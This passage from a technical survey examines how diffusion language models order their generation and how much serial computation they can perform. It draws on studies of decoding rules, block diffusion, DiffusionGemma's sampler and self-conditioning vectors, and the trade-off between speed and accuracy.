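These decoders choose which of the network's predictions to accept in the same step. At best, they reduce the total correlation within every step to zero. In a calculation with one correct answer, the total correlation is already zero for any grouping of tokens, so all the error comes from the predictions themselves.

A good decoder can still help by waiting to predict a token until the canvas holds the results that the prediction needs, for example by filling the rows of Rule 110 in order. This avoids wasted steps, but $T$ steps still run at most $TL$ layers, however well the decoder groups the tokens.

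A decoder that waits for high-confidence tokens may therefore take more steps on a longer calculation, and then it is no longer doing fixed-step generation. If a developer caps the number of steps, the decoder must eventually choose tokens with low confidence. The 40 steps on GSM8K do not show how such a decoder would handle long calculations, since grade-school problems need only a few sequential operations.

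## How trained diffusion models behave on sequential tasks

A diffusion model can generate text in any order, but trained models often solve mathematical problems roughly from left to right. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, attribute this mainly to the training text. They argue that web pages and worked solutions run in one direction, so a model trained on them learns to reconstruct text in that direction even though diffusion training does not require it.

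### Measuring dependence in the training text

Their measure, SeqDep (sequential dependence), starts by splitting a text into segments $s_1, \dots, s_N$. An autoregressive model then scores each segment twice, once with the prompt $x$ and all the earlier segments in view, and once with only the prompt. SeqDep is the average gain in log probability:

$$\text{SeqDep} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\Big(\log p(s_n \mid x, s_{<n}) - \log p(s_n \mid x)\Big)$$

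A score near zero means the earlier segments hardly help predict the later ones, so a model could write them all at once. Li and colleagues found high scores on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and on OpenR1-Math, a set of long mathematical solutions. In the solutions, the dependence grew as the reasoning went on.

A high SeqDep score does not show that the text must be written from left to right. If the scoring model's probabilities were exact, $(N-1)$ times SeqDep would on average equal the total correlation among the segments, which does not depend on their order. In a proof, for example, the end also makes the beginning easier to guess.

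SeqDep does not measure serial depth either. A name that recurs in every paragraph raises the score, though copying a name takes almost no computation. For repeated squaring, an ideal scoring model could compute every remainder from the prompt, so SeqDep would be zero. A real scoring model can do one squaring in a pass but not a thousand, so it would predict each remainder far better if given the previous one. The score therefore depends partly on how much the scoring model can compute in one pass.

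### Changing only the decoding rule

Li and colleagues kept the network, the number of tokens and the number of steps fixed and changed only the rule for choosing which positions to fill. One rule chose the leftmost masks, another chose the positions where the network was most confident, and a third chose at random. They computed ARness, the share of choices that fell on the leftmost remaining mask. The table gives their results on mathematical problems.

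| Model | ARness, most confident first | Accuracy, most confident first | Accuracy, leftmost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.73 | 51.9% | 71.9% |
| Dream-7B | 0.92 | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Dream nearly always assigns its highest confidence to the next token, so decoding the most confident token first is almost the same as decoding from left to right. Decoding in random order brought ARness, a measure of how closely generation follows left-to-right order, close to zero, but accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH) collapsed. Li and colleagues conclude that current models reason well only by giving up genuine parallelism.

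The random rule is a harsh test, however, because it often fills in an answer before the results the answer depends on, as in the Rule 110 example. The collapse shows that these models need a sensible order, but not necessarily left to right. Part of LLaDA's ARness of 0.73 comes from the decoder. LLaDA did so badly with fully random unmasking that the researchers made it work through the canvas in blocks from left to right, finishing each before starting the next, under both the random and the confidence rule.

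Fast-dLLM, a popular method for speeding up diffusion models, raised ARness to 0.87 for LLaDA and 0.94 for Dream, with almost no change in accuracy. It seems to make the models generate text in much the same order as before, only faster.

### Training on several solutions at once

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy called NAP. A stronger model wrote several independent solutions to each problem, some of them wrong, and the researchers combined these into one training example that ended with a summary and the correct answer. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on about 103,000 examples. The model's output has room for three solutions of 330 tokens each and a summary of 32, and the decoder has to fill in part of every solution at each step. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same solutions in the usual sequential format. The table shows Dream's accuracy on GSM8K.

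| Steps | Tokens per step | Original Dream-7B | Sequential training | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 35.0% | 46.5% | 60.9% |
| 336 | 3 | 49.4% | 56.9% | 70.9% |
| 512 | 2 | 58.5% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 68.9% | 78.0% | 83.6% |

On GSM8K, NAP improved LLaDA by at most 2.4 percentage points over sequential training, compared with 14.4 for Dream. On MATH-500, the largest gains were similar, at 8.8 points for LLaDA and 7.6 for Dream.

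Most of the improvement came from the new training examples. With the ordinary confidence rule, the retrained Dream still reached 57.4 percent at 256 steps, and at 1,024 steps it did slightly better than with NAP's decoder. Without the retraining, NAP's decoder made Dream worse.

NAP generates several solutions in parallel but does not shorten the chain of reasoning in each. With three solutions and four tokens per step, each solution receives only about 1.3 tokens per step, so a 330-token solution still develops over 256 steps. A single solution filling the whole canvas would receive four tokens at every step. NAP's parallelism is therefore mostly between solutions, where tokens depend on one another much less than they do within one. The summary can also draw on three attempts instead of one. With the total number of tokens fixed, Dream scored 75.4 percent with one solution and 83.6 percent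 with three. The method uses parallel hardware well, but it would do little for a problem whose shortest solution is a long chain of reasoning.

### Accuracy and the number of steps

In *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier described a conflict between writing tokens in parallel and reasoning in causal order. They ran LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with 1 to 1,024 denoising steps on BigGSM, a set of word problems that need longer reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply once there were fewer steps than tokens. For solutions of about 80 tokens with a limit of 128, using 64 steps lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent, and using 32 lowered it by about 40 percent. The researchers recommend at least one step per token, but found that for outputs of more than 256 tokens, a diffusion model could need up to twice as many steps as tokens to match an autoregressive model.

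This drop is unlikely to come from a lack of serial depth. Even 32 steps of a 32-layer network apply 1,024 layers in sequence, and a word problem takes only a modest number of operations. Joint-sampling error could produce the same curve, and so could a sampler that fixes tokens before the results they depend on. The network may also have learned from step-by-step solutions to do only a little calculation in each pass.

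Accuracy rose until 512 steps and then levelled off. Extra steps helped a lot on easy problems but little on hard ones. If a shortage of steps were the main obstacle on the hard problems, we would expect them to keep improving after the easy ones had stopped. Chen and colleagues also report "over-diffusion", a loss of accuracy from too many steps, but they show a drop of only 44.9 to 44.4 percent.

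Their theoretical explanation also has a weakness, because a task can be sensitive to its starting state without needing serial depth. They call a task serial if tiny changes to its starting state lead to different later states, and prove that such tasks are hard to predict several steps ahead. But flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity, and parity has a fast parallel solution.

The remedies tested had mixed results. Prompts that told the model to work through ordered steps usually lowered accuracy. On MATH-500, Dream fell from 37.0 to 16.2 percent with "least-to-most" prompting, which asks for simpler subproblems first. A prompt designed to encourage parallel work raised Dream's MATH-500 score from 37.0 to 43.6 percent and LLaDA-8B's BigGSM score from 48.0 to 55.7 percent. Stopping generation once the tokens had stayed the same for three consecutive steps improved accuracy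 at 1,024 steps from 44.3 to 46.9 percent. Taking more independent samples, up to 32, steadily raised the chance that at least one was correct, but a user would still need a way to recognise the correct one.

How accuracy changes with the number of steps also depends heavily on the decoder and the training. *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested 1 to 256 steps on GSM8K, MATH-500, Sudoku and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Two of its decoders often did best with half as many steps as tokens, and standard diffusion decoding usually peaked at even fewer steps. On Countdown, standard decoding scored 0.78 percent at 16 steps and zero at every other setting, so adding steps evidently cannot help a model that is failing for some other reason.

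In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), going from two tokens per step to eight lowered accuracy on GSM8K by at most one percentage point. With 512-token outputs, for example, accuracy fell from 87.1 to 86.5 percent. This result may not show how many tokens the finished model can write at once, because the paper attributes the small drop to poorer samples during training.

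A tight limit on steps also affects when the answer appears. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) varied the number of steps for LaViDa, a diffusion model that also reads images, while keeping its output at 64 tokens. With eight steps, LaViDa often produced its final answer in the first few steps, before most of the reasoning. With 16 or 32 steps, the answer tended to come later, though many still came early.

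### Tests with a known chain

Benchmarks such as GSM8K mix reading, planning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of a limit on serial depth. A better test would use problems where the researcher can set the number of dependent steps, and would vary the number of denoising steps separately. Such experiments appear to be rare.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark of 1,000 problems at four levels of difficulty. Each problem hides the values of a few variables in distracting text and asks for the result of a formula. They asked LLaDA to print the answer before its reasoning, gave it 256 steps for 256 tokens, and recorded the step at which the whole answer was in place.

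| Formula | Leftmost first | Most confident first |
|---|---|---|
| $X + Y + Z$ | Step 10 | Step 10 |
| $X + Y - Z$ | Step 10 | Step 13 |
| $(X + Y) \times Z$ | Step 12 | Step 63 |
| $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$ | Step 13 | Step 203 |

The confidence rule postpones difficult answers, even when they come first on the page. But the levels differ more in arithmetic difficulty than in chain length. The first three formulas all contain two operations, and the fourth contains three. The jump from step 13 to step 63 comes with the switch to multiplication. Even with the delay, LLaDA got only one answer right at the hardest level.

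Chen and colleagues measured how accuracy on BigGSM changes with the number of reasoning steps in a problem. Diffusion models stayed 90 percent accurate up to about as many steps as autoregressive models, but their accuracy fell to 10 percent with fewer steps than autoregressive models' did. This is consistent with long chains being especially hard for diffusion, although weaker training could have the same effect.

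*LADDER* (2026) measured how many steps a diffusion model took to answer questions that require combining facts from several documents, using a sampler that accepted every token above a confidence threshold. The model needed an average of 41.7 steps with no documents, 15.2 with retrieved documents, and 12.8 with the correct documents. *LADDER* attributes the reduction to evidence resolving the dependencies between tokens. But random passages also cut the average, to 24.1, so the number of steps is at best a rough indication of how much reasoning remains. The differences were smaller for questions with longer reasoning chains.

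State tracking, where a model follows a situation through a series of changes, would be an especially useful test because the number of changes sets the length of the chain. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives one example, in which three footballers swap positions three times. The model wrote down each player's position after every swap, made a mistake on the third, wrote "wait", and corrected itself in the text that followed. A single example cannot show how accuracy would change with thirty swaps, or with half as many denoising steps.

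### The order in which models settle on tokens

Zhong and colleagues evaluated eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and studied the order in which the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2-flash generates tokens. They measured this order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of tokens and is 1 if the model always finishes the left-hand token first, 0 if position makes no difference, and −1 if the order is reversed. LLaDA2-flash works through blocks from left to right, so they looked at the order within blocks. Tau was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, and lower for language understanding and for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

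The tokens that LLaDA2-flash wrote in the same step were mostly formulaic, such as line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases. It also wrote more tokens per step in correct answers than in wrong ones. Of the eight models, those closest in accuracy to autoregressive models tended to use small blocks. OpenPangu-7B, for example, worked in blocks of four tokens and wrote them one at a time.

DiffusionGemma is much less orderly. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded when its sampler first accepted each position, which happens once the model's uncertainty about the token is low enough. Tau was 0.51 on GSM8K and 0.43 and 0.60 on two sets of programming tasks. If DiffusionGemma had filled blocks of 16 tokens strictly in order, tau would have been about 0.95 on all three. On structured JSON data, tau was −0.04, so the order of acceptance was almost unrelated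 to position.

DiffusionGemma accepted about 25 tokens at a time on GSM8K. Across the six kinds of prompt, it finished in an average of 3 to 17 rounds of acceptance, although the settings allowed 48 denoising steps. In 600 outputs, Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 cases where the model withdrew a token it had accepted.

The diffusion model built on Gemma 4 scored between 66 and 73 percent on GSM8K, compared with 70 percent for Gemma 4 itself, which is autoregressive. This suggests that good performance on short word problems does not require a strict left-to-right order. However, the comparison used only about 30 questions of each kind. Both models also scored below the 78 percent that the much smaller LLaDA-8B reached in Oved and Wolf's tests, so the output limit or the scoring method may have lowered both results.

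When LLaDA isn't forced to write from left to right, it often writes the answer before the reasoning. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA-8B a canvas of 512 positions and 512 steps. On MATH-500, it fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 74 percent of cases. Restricting it to positions within 16 places of the leftmost mask raised accuracy by about eight percentage points. Both versions used the same number of steps and wrote the same number of tokens per step, so the gain came from the order. On a canvas of 1,024 positions, LLaDA reasoned first more often without the restriction, and the gain almost disappeared. Dream nearly always wrote its answer after the reasoning, regardless of canvas size.

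Yeom and colleagues then tested the answer's timing directly. They made GSM8K questions multiple-choice, reserved one canvas position for the answer letter, and blocked that position until about halfway through generation. In a comparison run, they blocked a reasoning token for the same period.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
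| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

This is strong evidence that answering too early lowers accuracy. However, the reserved position made early answers more likely than they are in ordinary text, so the size of the effect may be different there.

Answering before reasoning may also explain why step-by-step prompts gave Chen and colleagues disappointing results. On GSM8K, Yeom and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" increased the share of answers that came before the reasoning from 16 to 25 percent. With the added prompt, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 74.3 percent when it could fill any position, but stayed at about 83 percent when it had to work near the leftmost mask.

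This is compatible with ReasonOrderQA, where LLaDA left hard answers until late, because the confidence rule depends on the network's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### Puzzles and other cases where free order helps

Some puzzles have no natural left-to-right order. In Sudoku, the first blank may be one of the hardest to fill. Work from 2024 and early 2025, including papers by Jiacheng Ye's and Jaeyeon Kim's groups, found that models that could choose their generation order did better than left-to-right models on Sudoku and on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to match people to houses, pets and so on. More recently, Zhong and colleagues reported an advantage for diffusion models on variants of Sudoku. The models tended to fill the easy blanks first and use them to settle the harder ones.

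These advantages come from choosing the order, and they do not show that a few steps are enough. An autoregressive model that must write the grid row by row has to guess the first blank before it has worked out the others. With room for intermediate text, it could solve the blanks in any order and copy out the grid at the end. A diffusion model that fills easy blanks first also builds a chain of partial results. In the Sudoku experiments by Wewer and colleagues, accuracy was highest when the model filled in one digit at a time.

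Yu and colleagues found a similar advantage with answer-first prompts. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored about 55 percent when it had to put the answer first, close to its usual accuracy, while the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B scored about 23 percent. Qwen scored well above LLaDA when it could reason first. Being able to generate tokens in any order is therefore useful when the required format puts conclusions before reasons, as some data formats do.

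Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that letting diffusion models choose their generation order can hurt their performance on mathematics and programming problems. They had LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream generate 256 tokens in 256 steps, either strictly from left to right or by confidence within blocks of 32 tokens. With one attempt per problem, the confidence rule was competitive and often better. With many attempts, left-to-right generation solved more problems. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, LLaDA was given 1,024 attempts per problem and solved 21.3 percent of the problems with left-to-right order but not with the confidence rule. The reverse was true for 0.6 percent.

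Ni and colleagues attribute this to the confidence rule postponing words such as "therefore" and "since". A solution can take different directions at these words, but by the time the model fills them in, the text after them has already fixed the direction. As a result, the model's attempts are too similar. They raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K to 89.1 percent by using left-to-right order during reinforcement learning, and the trained model could still write several tokens per step.

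Diffusion models have succeeded on puzzles, but it is not yet clear which everyday problems suit them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) lists as an open question which problems DiffusionGemma solves much better than Gemma.

### Task, training text or decoding rule

A model may generate text from left to right because the task requires that order, because it learned the order from its training text, or because the decoding rule favours it. Each of the main comparisons can distinguish between only some of these causes.

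| Comparison | What changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA under different decoding rules (Li and colleagues, Yeom and colleagues) | The rule | Why the network finds some tokens easier than others |
| LLaDA before and after training on long solutions (Li and colleagues) | The training text | Whether the task would impose the same order anyway |
| DiffusionGemma on mathematics and on JSON (Asaria and colleagues) | The kind of output | Whether the order is necessary or learned |
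| LLaDA and Dream on the same problems (Yeom and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) | The training history | Which difference in training matters |

The decoding rule has a large effect on LLaDA, which may write the answer first when it can fill any position but works mostly from left to right when it generates in blocks. The rule cannot fully explain the order, since DiffusionGemma used the same rule for mathematics and JSON. A confidence rule also has no built-in preference for the left. It picks the next word only if the network's confidence is highest there, which often happens because the words just before it are already in place.

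Training also affects ARness. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on long mathematical solutions, its ARness under the confidence rule rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Dream's rose only from 0.92 to 0.93, but it had little room to rise. Unlike LLaDA, Dream began as an autoregressive model, which probably helps explain why it stays closer to left-to-right order. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

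The evidence that the task itself needs a left-to-right order is weaker. Mathematical text normally presents each result before the ones that use it, so generating in page order looks the same as generating in dependency order. Printing the answer first separates the two, and in that test, when LLaDA's confidence rule filled in the answer depended on its difficulty instead of its position. A stricter test would train models on solutions with the steps printed in reverse. A model that still worked out the early results first would be following the dependencies, while one that started at the top of the page would be following the order of the training text. The experiments so far support the claim that reasoning tasks need partial results before answers, but not the stronger claim that they need tokens generated one at a time from left to right.

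## How current designs bring back iterations and intermediate text

A diffusion model that must compute partial results before it can answer has to store them between passes of the network. Current designs differ in where they store these results, which determines how much serial depth each design can add.

| Design | What the next pass receives | What limits the added depth |
|---|---|---|
| More denoising steps | The tokens already on the canvas | The step limit and, in standard masked diffusion, the number of masks |
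| Remasking and revision | The tokens the sampler kept or corrected | The step limit |
| Blocks or canvases in order | The finished text of earlier blocks | The length of the output |
| Written reasoning | Finished text that spells out partial results | The length of the reasoning |
| Self-conditioning vectors | A summary of the last pass's predictions | The step limit for one canvas |

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, uses some form of all five. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) has enough measurements to work out how much they slow generation.

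### More steps and the freedom to revise

The simplest change is to add more denoising steps, but standard masked diffusion writes each token only once, so steps beyond the number of masks have no effect. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this limit to training, which never teaches the network to correct tokens. Developers can add revision by turning a few written tokens back into masks (remasking) or by fine-tuning the network to overwrite tokens directly.

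DiffusionGemma uses random tokens in place of masks, both to fill its initial canvas and to corrupt its training examples. Since any token may be noise, the network learns to treat every token as possibly wrong. Kuleshov and colleagues call this uniform-state diffusion. They write that masked models usually train faster and reach better perplexity, while uniform-state models can sample faster because they can correct their errors.

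The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an example in which the user asks for the value of $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 writes −1, works through the calculation, and then has to correct its answer. DiffusionGemma's top prediction is also −1 at first, but it changes to −15 and then to the correct −25 as the model fills in the working further down the canvas. The whole process takes five steps. An autoregressive model could not have used these partial results before writing the answer, because they come after it in the text.

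### Denoising steps as a chain of thought

In *Diffusion of Thought* (2024), Ye, Gong and colleagues made an early attempt to use denoising steps for reasoning by training small diffusion models on worked solutions. In the basic version, the model refines all the lines of a solution and the answer together. In the multi-pass version, it writes one line at a time, adding each finished line to the problem statement before starting the next. Some training examples contained the model's own mistakes so that it would learn to recover from them.

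On five-digit multiplication, SEDD-small, a diffusion model with 170 million parameters, got every answer right and solved 55.5 problems per second. GPT-2 small, an autoregressive model of similar size, also got every answer right with a chain of thought, but solved 1.5 per second. However, multiplication is easy to parallelise, since constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do it. On GSM8K, SEDD-small was more accurate than GPT-2 small, at 45.3 percent against 39.0, but half as fast.

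The multi-pass version has the most sequential structure, but it lowered SEDD-small's GSM8K score to 43.2 percent and cut its speed to a fifth. It raised the score of another diffusion model, Plaid, from 32.6 to 37.7 percent. The GSM8K problems are too short to show much about whether the extra depth is useful.

*Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the denoising process. Ordinary diffusion training does not directly reward useful partial results. This method treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the whole series of steps if the final answer is correct. For LLaDA, the action includes choosing which tokens to unmask. A small added module scores the masked positions, and the sampler draws positions one after another, favouring those with high scores, so training can adjust the unmasking order.

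On mathematics and programming tasks, LLaDA and SEDD did better with this method than with other kinds of supervised or reinforcement learning. According to the paper, limited data and computing power left much room for improvement. The method teaches the model to use its existing depth, without adding any passes. Since only the final answer earns a reward, the intermediate canvases need not resemble a written argument.

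### Generating blocks in order

The multi-pass version of Diffusion of Thought generates one line of reasoning at a time. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, developed a general method for generating text in stages, which Kuleshov and colleagues describe as the mainstream way to produce text of variable length. The model divides the text into $B$ blocks and denoises them in order, each conditioned on all the earlier ones:

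$$\log p(x) \;=\; \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p\,(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

This is the autoregressive formula with blocks in place of tokens. If each block holds one token, the model is autoregressive, and if a single block holds the whole text, it is an ordinary diffusion model.

After finishing a block, the model makes one more pass over the clean tokens and stores the vectors that later blocks will need. It cannot reuse the vectors from the denoising steps because it computed them from a noisy version of the block. The stored vectors depend only on the finished text, so a partial result reaches the next block only if the model has expressed it in tokens.

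With $T$ steps per block, the longest chain can run through about $BTL$ layers, and $B$ grows with the length of the output. A block diffusion model therefore uses fixed-step generation within each block but not for the text as a whole. If it writes enough intermediate text, it can in principle carry out an inherently sequential calculation, as a model can with a chain of thought. However, *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out that no block can start until the previous one is complete, which limits parallelism.

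### Inside a DiffusionGemma canvas

DiffusionGemma was converted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion took less than a tenth as many training tokens as training the original model. DiffusionGemma uses the same weights to process the prompt and finished text with a causal mask and to denoise a 256-token canvas without one.

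In each denoising step, the network predicts a distribution for every position, and the sampler draws a token from each. It then accepts positions from most to least certain until their total entropy reaches a limit of 0.1, and replaces all the other tokens with new random ones.

This budget limits joint-sampling error. If the network's marginals are exact, the total correlation among the accepted tokens is at most the sum of their entropies, excluding the largest, and the sampler keeps that sum below 0.1. The budget is so strict that if the network gave every position a 99 percent chance of one token and a 1 percent chance of another, the sampler would accept only two tokens in that step.

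The sampler stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step. If this has not happened by step 48, it stops anyway, however high the entropy is. In both cases, it outputs the most likely token at every position.

In thinking mode, DiffusionGemma averaged about 12 steps per canvas across the benchmarks, ranging from 9 on GSM8K to 17 on programming-contest problems from Codeforces. Harder tasks tend to take more steps, but the stopping rule depends on the model's confidence rather than its progress. Before fine-tuning on Sudoku, DiffusionGemma used about 41 steps per puzzle and solved none. Afterwards it used 11 and solved 84 percent. Earlier in training, the model sometimes repeated a single token and became so confident that the sampler stopped too soon.

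The developers also tried a task they regard as sequential, generating 20 binary digits where each new digit is 1 if the previous two differ and 0 if they match. DiffusionGemma took seven steps, compared with four when it applied the same rule to digits in the prompt. But starting from 0 1, the rule produces 0 1 1 over and over, so the model may have recognised the pattern. The digits can also be computed in parallel, whatever the starting digits are. This one prompt is weak evidence about long calculations.

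### Vectors that carry unfinished work

If the next step saw only the tokens, the sampler's random replacements would erase much of what the network had computed. For example, if the network gives one word a 60 percent chance at a position and another word a 40 percent chance, the sampler will probably reject the position as too uncertain and put a random token there.

DiffusionGemma preserves the prediction in a self-conditioning vector. It averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and weights each by its probability:

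$$z_i \;=\; \mathrm{FFW}\Big(\sum_v p_i(v)\,E_v\Big)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, $E_v$ is that token's embedding, and FFW is a small feedforward network. The next pass receives $z_i$ along with the canvas. Google describes $z_i$ as a memory of the model's earlier predictions and its confidence in them. In the example, $z_i$ would lie between the embeddings of the two words, somewhat closer to the first.

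Self-conditioning does not raise the limit of $TL$ layers for $T$ steps, but it makes more of that depth usable, because a calculation can continue through positions where the model has not yet settled on a token. Kuleshov and colleagues write that passing on such vectors greatly improves both quality and sampling speed. (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* examines whether people can interpret them.)

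The vectors start at zero on each new canvas, so the model can pass new information from one canvas to the next only through the 256 finished tokens. Its vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so each token carries at most 18 bits and a full canvas about 4,600.

### Reasoning spread over many canvases

DiffusionGemma also inherited Gemma 4's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The reasoning usually fills many canvases. The table uses figures from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* and lists each value first without thinking, then with it.

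| Benchmark | Steps per canvas | Passes per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 14.1 → 12.6 | 91 → 391 | 50.8 → 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 13.4 → 15.1 | 48 → 443 | 64.6 → 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 14.0 → 13.8 | 196 → 582 | 60.6 → 69.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 7.5 → 9.1 | 13 → 43 | 95.8 → 96.3 |

The number of steps per canvas hardly changes, so almost all the extra depth comes from writing more text. On AIME, four times as many passes raise the score by 18 points, but on GSM8K, where problems are short, the gain is only half a point. The scores do not isolate the effect of serial depth, since longer reasoning also gives the model room to check its work.

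Thinking was harder to convert than direct answering. Early in fine-tuning, the model's reasoning often broke down into stuttering or loops, and it became coherent only after much longer training.

DiffusionGemma can still generate one token at a time, which allows a comparison. The next table shows results with thinking turned on. In these results, Gemma 4 uses multi-token prediction, in which a small extra predictor drafts a few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass.

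| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Average tokens per answer | 7,207 | 5,184 | 4,001 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

On AIME, the converted weights score four points below Gemma 4 when they generate one token at a time, and another 15 points lower when they generate in parallel. On LiveCodeBench, most of the loss comes from the conversion rather than from parallel generation.

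Hard mathematics may need more serial depth than diffusion provides, which would explain the AIME result. Joint-sampling errors or shorter reasoning could also cause it, since the diffusion mode's reasoning is shorter by about 1,200 tokens per answer. A comparison at equal reasoning length would help separate these causes.

Both models score above 96 percent on GSM8K here, so the output limit or the scoring method probably lowered Asaria and colleagues' results.

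### Mercury, LLaDA and other large models

The other large open models also generate blocks in order, but their blocks are much smaller. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, the LLaDA family uses blocks of 32 tokens and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion uses blocks of 16. In Google DeepMind's tests, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 Flash averaged 4.6 tokens per pass and the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron Diffusion averaged 1.8, compared with 19.7 for DiffusionGemma. At those rates, a 4,096-token text would take LLaDA about 890 passes and Nemotron about 2,300.

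LLaDA 2.1 Flash scored 80.0 on AIME, above DiffusionGemma, while Nemotron scored 40.0. The models differ in size and training, so LLaDA's higher score may not be due to its extra passes. LLaDA also scored only 45.0 on GSM8K in the same tests. That is so low for a model that can solve AIME problems that something probably went wrong with the evaluation.

Inception's Mercury models are proprietary, so outsiders do not know how many passes they make. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes the February 2026 release as refining several blocks of text at once, but it is unclear from this description whether later blocks can start before earlier ones are finished. Mercury 2 relies on written reasoning. In Google DeepMind's tests, its AIME score rose from 82.5 at medium reasoning effort to 91.7 at high effort. Its average answer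 length across seven benchmarks rose from 1,222 to 3,882 tokens.

IlSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* reports that Mercury 2.5, from September 2026, also has adjustable reasoning. In October, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* announced Mercury 3, which the company says is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and generates 1,068 tokens per second. The company also claims that Mercury 3 gets better results than two fast autoregressive models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, notes that the benchmarks are self-reported. Speed figures also depend on test conditions. Google DeepMind measured about 600 tokens per second for Mercury 2 through a public service, while Inception reports about 1,000 on recent NVIDIA chips.

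Google DeepMind showed an earlier model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model of the time. According to The Decoder, Google had said nothing more about it as of February 2026.

### What distillation to fewer steps costs

Written reasoning adds passes, but developers also train models to need fewer. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that in progressive distillation, a model learns from its own outputs to do in one step what used to take two. Each round halves the number of steps, so six rounds would reduce 1,024 steps to 16.

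Each round of distillation also halves the number of layers a calculation can run through. The distilled model can match the original on tasks that didn't need all of the original's steps, but not on a calculation that needed every step, unless training also finds a shorter method.

Google DeepMind combined distillation with reinforcement learning. The model generated answers with many denoising steps, and training rewarded good answers and taught the model to reproduce them in fewer steps. Before this stage, its scores kept improving up to 192 steps per canvas, and with only 48 steps it often fell into loops. Afterwards, it produced nearly 20 tokens per pass instead of 5, and its average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose by 10 points.

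Distillation may have weakened the model even if the overall results don't show it, because the reward was applied at the same time and gains from one could hide a loss from the other. Two findings in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* give reason to suspect a loss. The finished model gains little from more than 48 steps per canvas, so allowing extra steps doesn't help much on a hard problem. Its outputs are also about half as long as before, and the developers acknowledge that this gives up some of the benefit of extended reasoning. They list the focus on very low latency among the causes of the remaining gap to Gemma 4.

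### How much of the speed advantage remains

A 4,096-token text fills 16 canvases in DiffusionGemma. At 12 to 16 steps per canvas, the model needs 192 to 256 denoising passes, plus 15 to encode the finished canvases. Gemma 4 needs 4,096 passes without drafting, so DiffusionGemma's chain of passes is 15 to 20 times shorter.

DiffusionGemma's speed advantage is smaller because each of its passes takes longer, about 13.6 milliseconds on one NVIDIA H100 chip compared with about 4.9 for Gemma 4. The following estimates apply those times to 4,096 tokens.

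| Method | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, 12 steps per canvas | 207 | 2.8 |
| DiffusionGemma, 16 steps per canvas | 271 | 3.7 |
| DiffusionGemma, 48 steps per canvas | 783 | 10.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, 256 steps per canvas | 4,111 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 4 with drafting | About 2,900 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 4 without drafting | 4,096 | 20.1 |

At its usual number of steps, DiffusionGemma is about four to five times as fast as Gemma 4 with drafting. At the 48-step limit, it is only about a quarter faster. If it had to take one step per token, it would be much slower than either version of Gemma 4.

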